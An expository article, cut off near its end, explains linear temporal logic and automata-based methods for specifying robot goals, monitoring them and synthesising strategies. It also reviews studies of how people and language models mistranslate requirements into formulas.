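# Linear temporal logic and games for specifying agents' goals and guaranteeing safety

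## Stating a goal as a formula about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time, such as "the robot eventually reaches the charging station and never enters the stairwell". An LTL formula is true or false of an entire course of events. Computer scientists first used LTL to state what programs ought to do, and researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence now also use it to state goals for agents. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, count it among the most widely adopted languages for this purpose, with uses ranging from planning when outcomes depend on chance to reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward). Much of its appeal is that, given a formula and a finite model of the world, an algorithm can either find a rule of behaviour that provably satisfies the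 formula or establish that none exists.

### Why a goal covers a whole course of events

The simplest way to state a goal is to name a final state, such as the parcel being at the door. Many goals can't be stated this way. "Deliver the parcel without crossing the lawn" also restricts the route, and "keep the water tank at least half full" has no end at all. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) deals with systems whose goals are of this last kind, called reactive systems. An operating system or a plant controller, for example, exists to maintain an interaction with its surroundings and has no final result to inspect. The paper therefore defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A program has the property if every sequence it can generate belongs to the set. The definition also covers runs that stop, because they can be extended forever with a dummy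 event.

Linear temporal logic comes from program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) objected that the classical theory of correctness dealt only with programs that compute something and finish, and so left out operating systems, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions, invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another will follow), and borrowed operators from philosophers' tense logic to express both. The examples were all programs, though Pnueli remarked in passing that the same framework applies to "Robot driving programs".

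### Propositions, traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in region a". A trace is an infinite sequence of sets, each listing the atomic propositions that are true at that step. For example, Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes {p} ∅ {p} ∅ … for a trace on which p holds at every other step. Steps have an order but no duration, so "eventually" in LTL sets no deadline. Pnueli deliberately did not address whether a response comes within ten microseconds or ten seconds.

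Larger formulas come from smaller ones by negation (¬), conjunction (∧) and two temporal operators, next (◯) and until (U). Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the standard definition. Write t for a trace and t|n for what remains of it after the first n steps. Then:

- an atomic proposition p is true of t if p holds at the first step of t;
- ¬φ is true of t if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true of t if both parts are;
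- ◯φ is true of t if φ is true of t|1;
- φ U ψ is true of t if there is some i such that ψ is true of t|i, and φ is true of t|j for every j smaller than i.

Until requires ψ to hold at some point, which the English word does not. It also requires less of φ than people tend to expect, since φ need not still hold when ψ first holds, and need never hold if ψ holds immediately.

The two most common operators are abbreviations. Eventually, ◇φ, stands for "true U φ" and means that φ holds at some step. Always, □φ, stands for ¬◇¬φ and means that φ holds at every step. Some authors write F for ◇, G for □ and X for ◯. The future includes the present step, so a robot already in region a has satisfied ◇a. Disjunction (∨) and implication (→) have their usual meanings.

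### A robot in a corridor

Take a corridor of five cells in a line, numbered 0 to 4. The proposition a is true in cell 0 and nowhere else, and b is true only in cell 4. A robot starts in cell 2 and moves one cell per step, at a cost of 1 per move. Suppose it goes

2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, …

and keeps shuttling between cells 3 and 4 for ever. Counting the start as step 0, a holds at step 2 and never again, while b holds at steps 6, 8, 10 and every even step after that.

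| Formula | Meaning | On this path | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇a | reach a at some point | true | a holds at step 2 |
| ◇(a ∧ ◇b) | reach a, and b then or later | true | a at step 2, b at step 6 |
| ¬b U a | stay out of b until a | true | b is false at steps 0 and 1, and a holds at step 2 |
| □◇b | b again and again, without end | true | from any step, another visit to cell 4 lies ahead |
| □¬b | never enter b | false | b holds at step 6 |
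| ◇a ∧ □¬b | reach a and never enter b | false | the second half fails at step 6 |
| □◇a | a again and again, without end | false | from step 3 on there is no further a |
| ◇□b | from some point on, b for good | false | b is false at every odd step |

Small changes to a formula can greatly change its meaning. A robot that went to cell 4, then to cell 0, then back to cell 4 would satisfy ◇(a ∧ ◇b), because that formula allows an early visit to b, but it would violate ¬b U a. Swapping the two operators in □◇b, which means that b is true infinitely often, gives ◇□b, which means that b eventually becomes true and stays true. The robot cannot satisfy ◇□b in this corridor because b is true in only one cell, and the robot has to leave that cell on its next move.

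The formula ◇a ∧ □¬b is a reach-avoid formula, the standard form for a task with a prohibition. The robot could have satisfied it by walking to cell 0 at a cost of 2 and then shuttling between cells 0 and 1. The formula needs ◇a because a robot could satisfy □¬b alone by pacing between cells 1 and 2 for ever. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) describes missions this way on a map of labelled cells, where "visit π₃ while avoiding π₅" becomes ◇π₃ ∧ □¬π₅.

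### What a finite observation can settle

A trace is infinite, but anyone watching the robot sees only the beginning of it, which is sometimes enough to decide whether the trace satisfies a formula. Amjad and colleagues set out three possible verdicts after a finite observation: true if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and "?" otherwise.

In the corridor, the verdict on ◇a is "?" at steps 0 and 1 and true from step 2 on, whatever the robot does later. The verdict on □¬b is "?" until step 6 and false from then on. The verdict on □◇b stays at "?" forever, because at every step the robot might still keep returning to cell 4 or never visit it again.

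These behaviours divide properties into classes, and the choice of method later depends on the class. A safety property, such as □¬b, is one whose violation always shows after finitely many steps. A reachability property, such as ◇a, is one whose fulfilment always shows after finitely many steps (Manna and Pnueli call this class "guarantee"). No finite observation confirms or refutes a recurrence property such as □◇a.

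Manna and Pnueli define the classes using a set of finite sequences, intuitively those in which things look good so far. A trace satisfies a safety property if all of its finite beginnings belong to the set, a reachability property if at least one does, a recurrence property if infinitely many do, and a persistence property if all but finitely many do. For example, if the set contains the sequences that end in b, the recurrence property is □◇b and the persistence property is ◇□b. Negation turns safety properties into reachability properties and recurrence properties into persistence properties, and vice versa. The classes overlap, since any safety property can also be written in the recurrence form. The remark about finite observations applies to formulas like □◇a that have no simpler form.

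A reach-avoid formula such as ◇a ∧ □¬b combines two classes of formula and has a limitation of each. An observer can refute it by seeing the robot in cell 4, where b holds. But no finite observation can confirm it, because a robot that has reached a may still enter b. A finite observation also can't reveal every violation. If the robot avoids b but never reaches a, the violation doesn't show at any step.

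All this assumes that the watcher knows nothing about the world and so must allow for every conceivable continuation. Bollig's monitors also use a model of the system and consider only the continuations possible in that model, which can settle a formula much earlier. For example, someone who knows the corridor's layout can declare ◇□b false before the robot has moved.

A monitor also cannot always work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before anything has happened, ◇a and ◇¬a each have the verdict "?", yet ◇a ∨ ◇¬a is already true, because a either holds at the first step or does not. If b and c are unrelated propositions, ◇b and ◇¬c also each have the verdict "?", but so does ◇b ∨ ◇¬c. Amjad and colleagues show that one can still build up the meaning of a formula from its parts, provided each part stands for a set of traces instead of a single verdict.

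### Tasks that end

Many tasks end at some point. A variant of LTL for such tasks, called LTLf, has the same syntax but evaluates formulas on finite traces. The definitions are nearly the same, except that ◯φ also requires a next step to exist, and "eventually" means by the end of the trace.

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, pointed out that □◇φ and ◇□φ, which differ on infinite traces, both mean "φ is true at the last step" on finite ones. For example, the finite path 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 satisfies □◇b, but one more step, back to cell 3, makes the formula false. Conditional requirements such as □(p → ◇q), "every p has a q at the same step or later", remain more useful on finite traces.

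Researchers in AI planning often prefer LTLf, partly because an intelligent agent typically takes on one task after another rather than devoting its whole life to a single one, as Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2024) observe in *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*. The other reason is that LTLf is usually easier to compute with. Algorithms for these problems turn the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace step by step. They usually need a deterministic automaton, in which the current state and input determine the next state. For finite traces, there are efficient procedures for making automata deterministic and as small as possible. For infinite traces, Weinhuber and colleagues describe making automata deterministic as "notoriously difficult in theory and in practice". To address this, they translate LTL into LTLf+, which can express everything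 LTL can. LTLf+, introduced in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), applies LTLf formulas to some, all, infinitely many or all but finitely many of an infinite trace's beginnings.

A finite trace is a complete run, whereas a finite observation may cover only part of one. If the cells 2, 1, 0, 1 are a complete run, □¬b is true of it in LTLf. If they are the first part of a run still in progress, the verdict is "?".

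### Bayes' rule

Formulas and automata deal in certainties. When something is unknown, such as the goal that a robot is pursuing, probabilities have to do the work, and Bayes' rule is the rule for revising them. It is simplest in terms of odds. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an observation E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. The probabilities before the observation are called the prior, and those after it the posterior.

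Suppose an onlooker in the corridor believes that the robot's goal is either ◇a or ◇b, with a prior of one half on each, and that in cells 1 to 3 the robot moves toward its target with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, independently at each step. The robot steps from cell 2 to cell 1, a move with probability 0.8 under ◇a and 0.2 under ◇b. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the posterior for ◇a is 0.8. A second step left, into cell 0, multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which gives a posterior of about 0.94. If the onlooker had started with odds of 1 to 9 for ◇a, the same two steps would have raised them to 16 to 9, a posterior of 0.64. The next step leaves the odds unchanged, because the robot can only move from cell 0 back to cell 1, so the move has probability 1 under both goals.

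By step 2, ◇a is true of this trace whatever follows, but the onlooker still assigns about a 6% probability to the robot having had the alternative goal. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan exclude □◇ and ◇□ formulas from their candidate goals for a related reason. A robot whose goal is to visit a region infinitely often can delay its first visit for any finite number of steps, so no finite stretch of its behaviour could establish that it has such a goal.

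### From formula to strategy

When the goal and the world are both known, an algorithm translates the formula into an automaton whose state records progress on the task. For infinite traces, this is typically a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The agent then plays a game against its environment and wins if the automaton accepts. Solving the game yields the winning region (the positions from which the agent can force its goal whatever the environment does) and a strategy, which picks the next move from the history so far. Hagemeier and colleagues describe this method for LTLf, where the agent wins by reaching a final state. If the environment's behaviour is uncertain, observations must supply or refine the model on which the strategy rests. If the formula is unknown, one must be inferred before anyone can plan for it, and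 this inference may also use automata. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan build an automaton for every candidate formula, use it to compute the most efficient way to satisfy that formula from each cell, and derive the probabilities for Bayes' rule from the results.

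## Turning a formula into an automaton

An LTL formula is a condition on a whole infinite trace, but a robot or a monitor observes the trace one step at a time. An automaton can check the formula step by step because its current state records everything about the past that still affects whether the trace satisfies the formula. Questions about an infinite future then become questions about paths in a finite graph.

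### A three-state automaton built by hand

In the corridor of five cells, a holds in cell 0 and b in cell 4. The automaton for the reach-avoid formula ◇a ∧ □¬b needs only three states: the robot has visited neither end, it has reached a and never entered b, or it has entered b. From each state, the label of the new cell (the set of atomic propositions true there) determines the next state.

| Current state | Label ∅ | Label {a} | Label {b} |
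|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | a reached | rejected |
| a reached | a reached | a reached | rejected |
| rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

A label containing both a and b also leads to "rejected". The automaton starts in "waiting" and first reads the label of the starting cell. On the path 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … it stays in "waiting" for cells 2 and 1, moves to "a reached" at cell 0, remains in that state through cells 1, 2 and 3, and at cell 4 moves to "rejected", where it stays for good.

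A Büchi automaton has a set F of accepting states, which here contains only "a reached". A run on a trace is a sequence of states that begins in the initial state and follows transitions matching the successive labels. The run is accepting if it visits F infinitely often, and the automaton accepts the trace if at least one run on it is accepting. The path above visits "a reached" only four times, so the automaton rejects it. If one visit were enough, the automaton would accept this path even though it violates the formula. If the robot instead shuttled between cells 0 and 1 after reaching a, the automaton would stay in "a reached" forever and accept.

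Yoon and Sankaranarayanan prove that every formula of the form "reach all of these regions and avoid all of those" has an automaton whose accepting states lead only to one another or to a reject state with no exit.

### Computing the states from the formula

Finding the states takes no ingenuity. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, use a function af (for "after"), where af(φ, v) is the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy for φ to be true, given that the first label is v. An atomic proposition becomes "true" if v contains it and "false" if not. The function passes through ∧ and ∨ unchanged, and the temporal operators follow these rules:

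- af(◯φ, v) = φ
- af(◇φ, v) = af(φ, v) ∨ ◇φ
- af(□φ, v) = af(φ, v) ∧ □φ
- af(φ U ψ, v) = af(ψ, v) ∨ (af(φ, v) ∧ φ U ψ)

For ◇a ∧ □¬b, these rules turn the first half into "false ∨ ◇a" and the second into "true ∧ □¬b" after the label ∅, and together these simplify to the original formula. After {a}, the first half becomes true and only □¬b is left. After {b}, the second half becomes false, which makes the whole formula false. The three formulas ◇a ∧ □¬b, □¬b and "false" are the three states in the table.

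In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) also determine the accepting states from the formulas. An outstanding ◇ or U counts as rejecting and an outstanding □ as accepting, and the connectives combine these values in the usual way. So ◇a ∧ □¬b is rejecting, because its first half is, while □¬b is accepting. This works for obligations, the Boolean combinations of safety and reachability properties. Their automata are weak, meaning that states which can reach one another are either all accepting or all rejecting. These automata are almost as easy to minimise as automata on finite traces. Obligations are common, making up 40 of the 55 formulas in a well-known catalogue of specification patterns and at least 262 of the 959 LTL specifications collected by the Synthesis Competition, a contest for tools that build strategies from formulas.

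### The general translation

Formulas such as □◇a are not obligations. The standard translation for full LTL makes each state a set of subformulas that must hold from the current step on, and it imposes consistency rules on neighbouring states. A set that contains □φ must also contain φ, and the next set must contain □φ again. For until, the rule comes from the equivalence

φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ◯(φ U ψ)).

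A set that contains φ U ψ must either contain ψ, or contain φ and be followed by a set that contains φ U ψ. The atomic propositions in a set must agree with the current label. The rule for until allows a choice, so the automaton is nondeterministic and one trace can have many runs.

These rules alone allow a run to carry ◇b from each step to the next without b ever becoming true. The translation therefore adds one accepting set for each until subformula φ U ψ, including each ◇ subformula. The set consists of the states that either lack φ U ψ or contain ψ. An accepting run must visit each of these sets infinitely often. An automaton with several accepting sets is called a generalized Büchi automaton.

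The last step gets back to a single accepting set by making one copy of the automaton for each of the current sets. A run stays in the first copy until it visits the first set, continues in the second copy until it visits the second set, and so on, returning to the first copy after it visits the last set. The accepting states are the members of the first set in the first copy, which a run visits infinitely often exactly when it completes infinitely many rounds. Intersecting the sets would not work for a goal such as □◇a ∧ □◇b, to patrol both ends of the corridor forever. One accepting set contains the states where a holds and the other the states where b holds, and no state on the robot's run belongs to both.

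### What determinism costs

A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ sets of them, and the copying multiplies this by at most n, so the nondeterministic automaton is at most exponentially large. A deterministic automaton has exactly one run on each trace, so it has to represent all the combinations of choices still open. Esparza and colleagues show that what remains of a formula after finitely many steps of a trace can be built from its n subformulas using "and" and "or". At most 2^(2ⁿ) of these combinations are logically distinct. For n = 5, 2ⁿ is 32 and 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4.3 billion.

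No translation can avoid this growth in the worst case. An earlier lower bound had √n in the upper exponent, and *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* raised the √n to a constant multiple of n, which matches the upper bound.

Translating an automaton into an LTL formula is harder still and sometimes impossible. No LTL formula expresses "p holds at every even step" while leaving the odd steps free, although a small automaton can check it. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) gives a translation for automata that do not count in this way, but the resulting formulas can be triply exponential in length.

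### A formula that defeats deterministic Büchi automata

Size is not the only obstacle. The formula ◇□a, "from some point on, a for good", has no deterministic Büchi automaton at all.

Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton D accepted exactly the traces satisfying ◇□a. The trace on which a always holds satisfies the formula, so D visits an accepting state after some number n₁ of steps. Now let a fail once after those n₁ steps and hold forever afterwards. This trace also satisfies ◇□a, so D must visit an accepting state again, say n₂ steps after the failure. We can then insert another failure at that point and repeat the argument. Because D is deterministic, changing the rest of the trace doesn't affect its earlier visits to accepting states. Repeating this forever gives a trace on which a fails infinitely often but D still visits accepting states infinitely often. So D accepts a trace that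 violates ◇□a, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so it applies to deterministic Büchi automata of any size.

Two states are enough for a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. It stays in the first state for any number of steps, then jumps to the second, which is accepting and where it can stay only while a holds. The proof does not work for this automaton because each new failure of a can require a different run that jumps later.

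### Rabin, limit-deterministic and parity automata

One remedy is to keep determinism and strengthen the acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets (B, C), and a run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits B infinitely often and C only finitely often. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) gives a two-state deterministic Rabin automaton for ◇□a. The automaton enters one state after each step where a holds and the other after each step where a fails. B consists of the first state and C of the second.

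More pairs become useful when a formula nests the two kinds of operator. Esparza and colleagues discuss ◇□(a U b ∨ c). On a trace where a holds forever and b and c never do, af keeps returning the same formula, just as it would if b were allowed never to arrive, so the violation can't be detected from the state. If a U b is true infinitely often, however, b must keep arriving, so it is enough to check the weaker requirement that allows b never to arrive. For each set of until subformulas, their translation checks whether those subformulas are true infinitely often and whether the formula holds on that assumption. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the right set, while a deterministic Rabin automaton can have a pair for each set, since it accepts if any one pair is satisfied.

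An automaton that guesses can lead a planner to compute the wrong probability when chance is involved. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the agent picks actions and chance picks the next state with fixed probabilities. Suppose an automaton has to guess at the first step whether a will hold at the second, and accepts if the guess is right. It accepts every trace, because every trace has a run that guesses correctly. But if a holds at the second step with probability one half, any guess made in advance is right only half the time. A planner using this automaton would then compute a 0.5 probability of acceptance, when the true probability is 1.

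Limit-deterministic Büchi automata allow restricted guessing. Each has an initial part without accepting states and a deterministic part that it can never leave once it enters. In *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, Sickert, Esparza and colleagues make the initial part deterministic too, so the only choices are when to jump to the second part and which □ subformulas to guess will hold from then on. Under any fixed strategy, a finite MDP almost surely settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, and from then on the right guess is known. The automaton can safely wait until then to jump, so the computed maximum probability is correct. This does not hold for every limit-deterministic automaton. In general, such automata can only be used to establish whether a probability is 0, 1 or in between.

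In experiments by Sickert and colleagues (2016), the limit-deterministic automaton for the formula (□◇a₁ ∨ ◇□b₁) ∧ (□◇a₂ ∨ ◇□b₂) had 5 states. A direct translation to a Rabin automaton produced 13 states, and an older method that first builds a nondeterministic automaton produced 4,385. On some other formulas, the Rabin automata were smaller. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, chose limit-deterministic automata partly because Rabin automata can be doubly exponential in size. Sickert and colleagues proved that limit-deterministic automata can be too, so they are typically smaller but not guaranteed to be. Hau and Abate's other reason, that a single Büchi condition is easier to turn into a reward, does not depend on size.

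*Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) points out that even this restricted guessing fails against an opponent. For the formula ◇□a ∨ ◇□b, an automaton might jump either to a state that requires a forever or to one that requires b forever. In a world where a holds unless the opponent switches it permanently to b, every possible trace satisfies the formula. But the opponent can still defeat the automaton's guess by switching after it jumps to "a forever", or by never switching if it waits for b.

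Games therefore need a deterministic automaton, usually a parity automaton. A parity automaton assigns a number to each state or transition and accepts if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd (some papers use even). For ◇□a, the number is 1 when a holds and 2 when it fails. For □◇a, it is 1 when a holds and 0 when it fails. Adding 1 to every number turns the agent's goal into the opponent's, so both players have goals of the same form, which is not true of Rabin conditions. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives a translation that keeps the automaton's size within the doubly exponential bound.

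### Running the automaton alongside the world

An automaton tracks the task but does not represent walls or corridors. The product combines the automaton with a model of the world. Each product state is a pair (c, q) of a world state c and an automaton state q. The product can move from (c, q) to (c′, q′) if the world allows a move from c to c′ and the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading the label of c′. A pair (c, q) is accepting if q is accepting. If the world model is an MDP, the moves keep the probabilities they had in that model.

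Consider ◇(a ∧ ◇b), "reach a, and b then or later", in the corridor. The automaton needs three states: "a owed", "b owed" and "done". Five cells times three states gives 15 pairs, of which 13 are reachable from the start. The robot can never be in cell 0 with a still owed, or in cell 4 with only b owed, because arriving there changes the automaton's state. The shortest path from cell 2 to an accepting pair takes 6 moves, two to reach cell 0 and four to cross to cell 4:

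| Moves made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automaton state | a owed | a owed | b owed | b owed | b owed | b owed | done |

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan compute such costs with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the product. In their product, the automaton reads the label of the cell the robot is leaving, so it would register the same task as done after 7 moves.

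Reaching an accepting pair completes the task for ◇(a ∧ ◇b), but for ◇a ∧ □¬b the robot must also be able to continue forever without entering b. If the only exit from a led into b and the robot had to keep moving, the shortest-path computation would still return a path to an accepting pair, even though the task would be impossible. The general test for a Büchi condition is whether some accepting pair is reachable both from the start and from itself, because the robot can then repeat that loop forever.

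The product also removes the need for separate memory. Suppose the robot's strategy for ◇(a ∧ ◇b) may depend only on its current cell. In cell 1 it must go left on the way to a and right on the way to b. If it always goes left there, it shuttles between cells 0 and 1, and if it always goes right, it never reaches cell 0. (Tossing a coin in cells 1 to 3 would succeed with probability 1, but with no limit on how long it might take.) In the product, "cell 1 with a owed" and "cell 1 with b owed" are different states, so one fixed rule can send the robot left in the first and right in the second. Bozkurt states that, for MDPs in general, a memoryless strategy that maximises the probability of acceptance in the product becomes a finite-memory strategy in the world itself, with the automaton's state as its memory, and that this strategy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

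The product can be large, since N world states and m automaton states can produce N × m pairs. Hau and Abate compute its states only when the planner reaches them.

### Monitors and their verdicts

A monitor's verdicts (true, false or "?") differ from acceptance. In the automaton for ◇a ∧ □¬b, the accepting state "a reached" has the verdict "?", because b may still occur. Only the state "rejected" has a definite verdict, which is false. For a pure safety property such as □¬b, a shield only has to keep the system out of the rejected state. It does this by blocking any action after which the property could no longer be guaranteed.

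To compute verdicts, one builds an automaton for the formula and another for its negation. If no continuation of an observation can lead the first automaton to accept, the verdict is false. If no continuation can lead the second to accept, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is "?". This procedure can always be turned into a deterministic machine with a verdict attached to each state, even for ◇□a, because the machine only has to classify finite observations. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the machine can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Once built, however, it needs only one transition per step.

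No finite observation can prove or disprove □◇a, so its monitor has a single state and always outputs "?". The same is true of □(r → ◇s), "every request r eventually gets a response s". Fischer cites an earlier study in which 43 of 97 formulas from a catalogue of specification patterns had the verdict "?" after every possible finite observation.

A property is monitorable if every finite observation has some finite extension that settles the verdict. A single observation without such an extension makes the property non-monitorable. For example, q ∨ □◇p is not monitorable, because although the verdict is true at once if q holds at the first step, no verdict can ever be reached if q fails there. All obligations are monitorable because of the structure of their weak automata. From any state, some continuation leads into a group of states with no way out, and this settles the verdict because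 the group is either all accepting or all rejecting. Some traces of a monitorable property still never produce a verdict, since the definition requires only that a verdict remain possible.

For recurrence properties, a monitor can only produce something weaker than a verdict, such as a prediction with a confidence level, which Fischer proposes for probabilistic systems.

### What current tools can handle

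Software can carry out these constructions. Spot, an open-source library for C++ and Python, translates LTL into automata with any of the acceptance conditions above, determinises them, forms products and solves safety and parity games. It can also identify which of Manna and Pnueli's classes a formula belongs to. Duret-Lutz and colleagues built their method for obligations into Spot, so it is also available to tools that rely on the library. Owl, a Java library from Munich, also translates LTL into automata, and Bozkurt used a related tool, Rabinizer 4, to obtain limit-deterministic automata.

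Version 2.16 of Spot (2026), released on 3 September, can build parts of an automaton only as a search needs them, and it extends support for LTL with quantifiers over propositions. It also fixes a bug in one option of Spot's synthesis tool that could make the tool report a strategy for a specification that has none. A proof that a construction is correct does not cover the program that implements it, so Spot includes a program that checks different translators against one another. Version 2.16 also adds an option for LTLf synthesis that checks the finished strategy against the original formula.

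## Whether the formula says what was meant

Synthesis produces a strategy that satisfies the formula, even if the formula is not what anyone wanted. We cannot prove that a formula matches an intention, because an intention is not a mathematical object that a program could compare with the formula. People and language models often make mistakes when they translate intentions into formulas.

### Ready-made formulas

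One remedy is to avoid writing formulas from scratch. In the late 1990s Matthew Dwyer and colleagues compiled a catalogue of specification patterns, which are formulas with slots for the atomic propositions, written for common requirements. A pattern combines a requirement (something never happens, happens at some point, or comes before or after something else) with a scope, the stretch of time where the requirement applies. "Never b" over the whole trace is □¬b, and "never b after a" is □(a → □¬b). "Never b before a" is ◇a → (¬b U a), which few people would write unaided. It begins with "◇a →" because the requirement applies only to traces in which a happens.

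The table lists patterns that suit robot tasks. The symbol W stands for "weak until". The formula φ W ψ means that φ U ψ or □φ is true, so ψ does not have to happen.

| Task | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| avoid b | □¬b | never doing anything useful |
| visit a | ◇a | arriving after any delay, by any route |
| visit a, and b then or later | ◇(a ∧ ◇b) | an earlier visit to b |
| visit both, with no b before a | (¬b U a) ∧ ◇b | going back to a afterwards |
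| reach a while avoiding b | ◇a ∧ □¬b | any delay before a |
| no b unless a has come first | ¬b W a | neither ever happening |
| answer every r with an s | □(r → ◇s) | preventing r, a loophole that matters in games |

Patterns help with the operators, but someone still has to notice missing requirements. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalises a manual for booking business trips. One rule forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance (a weak until), and another forbids flights on routes under 500 km. An agent could obey both by checking the distance and then stopping, so the paper adds a third formula that requires a successful booking. The propositions must also name the route, or a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

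### How people misread LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, ran what they describe as the first study of misconceptions about LTL. The idea came from a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The study had four rounds. In 2020, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. The researchers picked out the questions that had exposed the most confusion and gave them to the next year's class of 57, to 29 researchers who had already met LTL, and in 2022 to 11 more students, who reasoned aloud as they worked. Participants had to judge whether a trace satisfies a formula, put formulas into English, and put English sentences into LTL. The shares of wrong translations were:

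| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people go wrong on ordinary formulas, since the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble. The English was also sometimes ambiguous. For "Blue will turn on", the expected answer was ◇blue, but some students also required the light to be off at first, which is a fair reading of "turn on". Still, every later guarantee depends on writing the formula correctly, and writing formulas was the task with the highest error rates, even among researchers.

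The most common mistake in writing formulas was to mishandle "always", usually by leaving it out. For example, someone who wants every request to get a response might write r → ◇s, but this formula only requires a response to a request made at the first step. If there is no request at that step, the formula is true even if every later request goes unanswered.

Participants had the most trouble reading formulas with until. Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 read φ U ψ as weak until, which allows ψ never to happen. Others thought that φ had to stop when ψ began. Some participants also assumed that nothing changes unless the formula mentions it, or that ◇□red requires the light to stay on from the first time it comes on. The light may go on and off any number of times before it stays on.

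Another common mistake was to write (□red) U (¬red), presumably to describe a light that stays on for a while and then goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable. Under the standard definition, however, it is true of any trace on which red is off at the first step, because U requires nothing of its left-hand side when its right-hand side already holds.

### Translation by language models

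Many recent systems have a language model write the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models given only a few examples in the prompt performed perfectly or nearly perfectly on most of its benchmark. The failures were hard to predict. All the models were right every time on one requirement the researchers had rated hard, but they often reversed the implication in another. Reversing "if the door is open, the alarm is on" gives a formula that allows the door to be open while the alarm is off.

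Language models translate requirements into formulas less accurately on harder tests. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct formulas at random and added rewritten versions of many of them. They used fixed rules to turn all the formulas into stilted English, then had three language models paraphrase the results. A translation counted as correct if Spot found it logically equivalent to the original formula. With examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right, GPT-5.5 got 67% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 47%. Stronger models have come out since. An earlier benchmark built on 43 formula templates had reported accuracies of 95% to 100%, but on its requirements the same five models scored between 67% and 76%.

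Accuracy fell as formulas grew more complex. The size of the smallest Büchi automaton found for the formula was the strongest predictor of failure, and the length of the English sentence hardly mattered. Random formulas with up to 80 symbols are unlike most things people want from a robot, so this trend matters more than the overall percentage. The English paraphrases were also unreliable. After reviewing those that no model had translated correctly, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points.

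When the propositions referred to coloured regions on a robot's map, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 48%. The rest of the process was far more reliable. The synthesis tool found a controller for 97% of the correct translations it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

To catch mistranslations, Bayat and colleagues turn each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it. This can expose the model's errors, but it helps much less when the user misunderstands LTL. For example, the rules render φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds", and Greenman's students had trouble with that operator. Checking the syntax does not help much either, because translations are usually well formed but often wrong, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026). They cite a benchmark for PDDL, a language for describing planning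 problems, on which only 25% to 34% of translations kept their meaning.

Anand and colleagues use test cases instead. One language model translates the manual, another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a conventional program reports every disagreement between the formulas and the labels. The models then revise the formulas or the labels until the two match or a set number of rounds has passed. Anand and colleagues describe agreement as evidence, not proof, of a faithful translation. Both models work from the same manual, so they could misread it in the same way.

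### A translation with a stated success rate

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical assurance. The method builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks a language model the same question ten times and takes the share of answers that name a symbol as the model's confidence in that symbol. This confidence can be badly wrong, so the method uses conformal prediction to calibrate it on tasks whose correct formulas are known.

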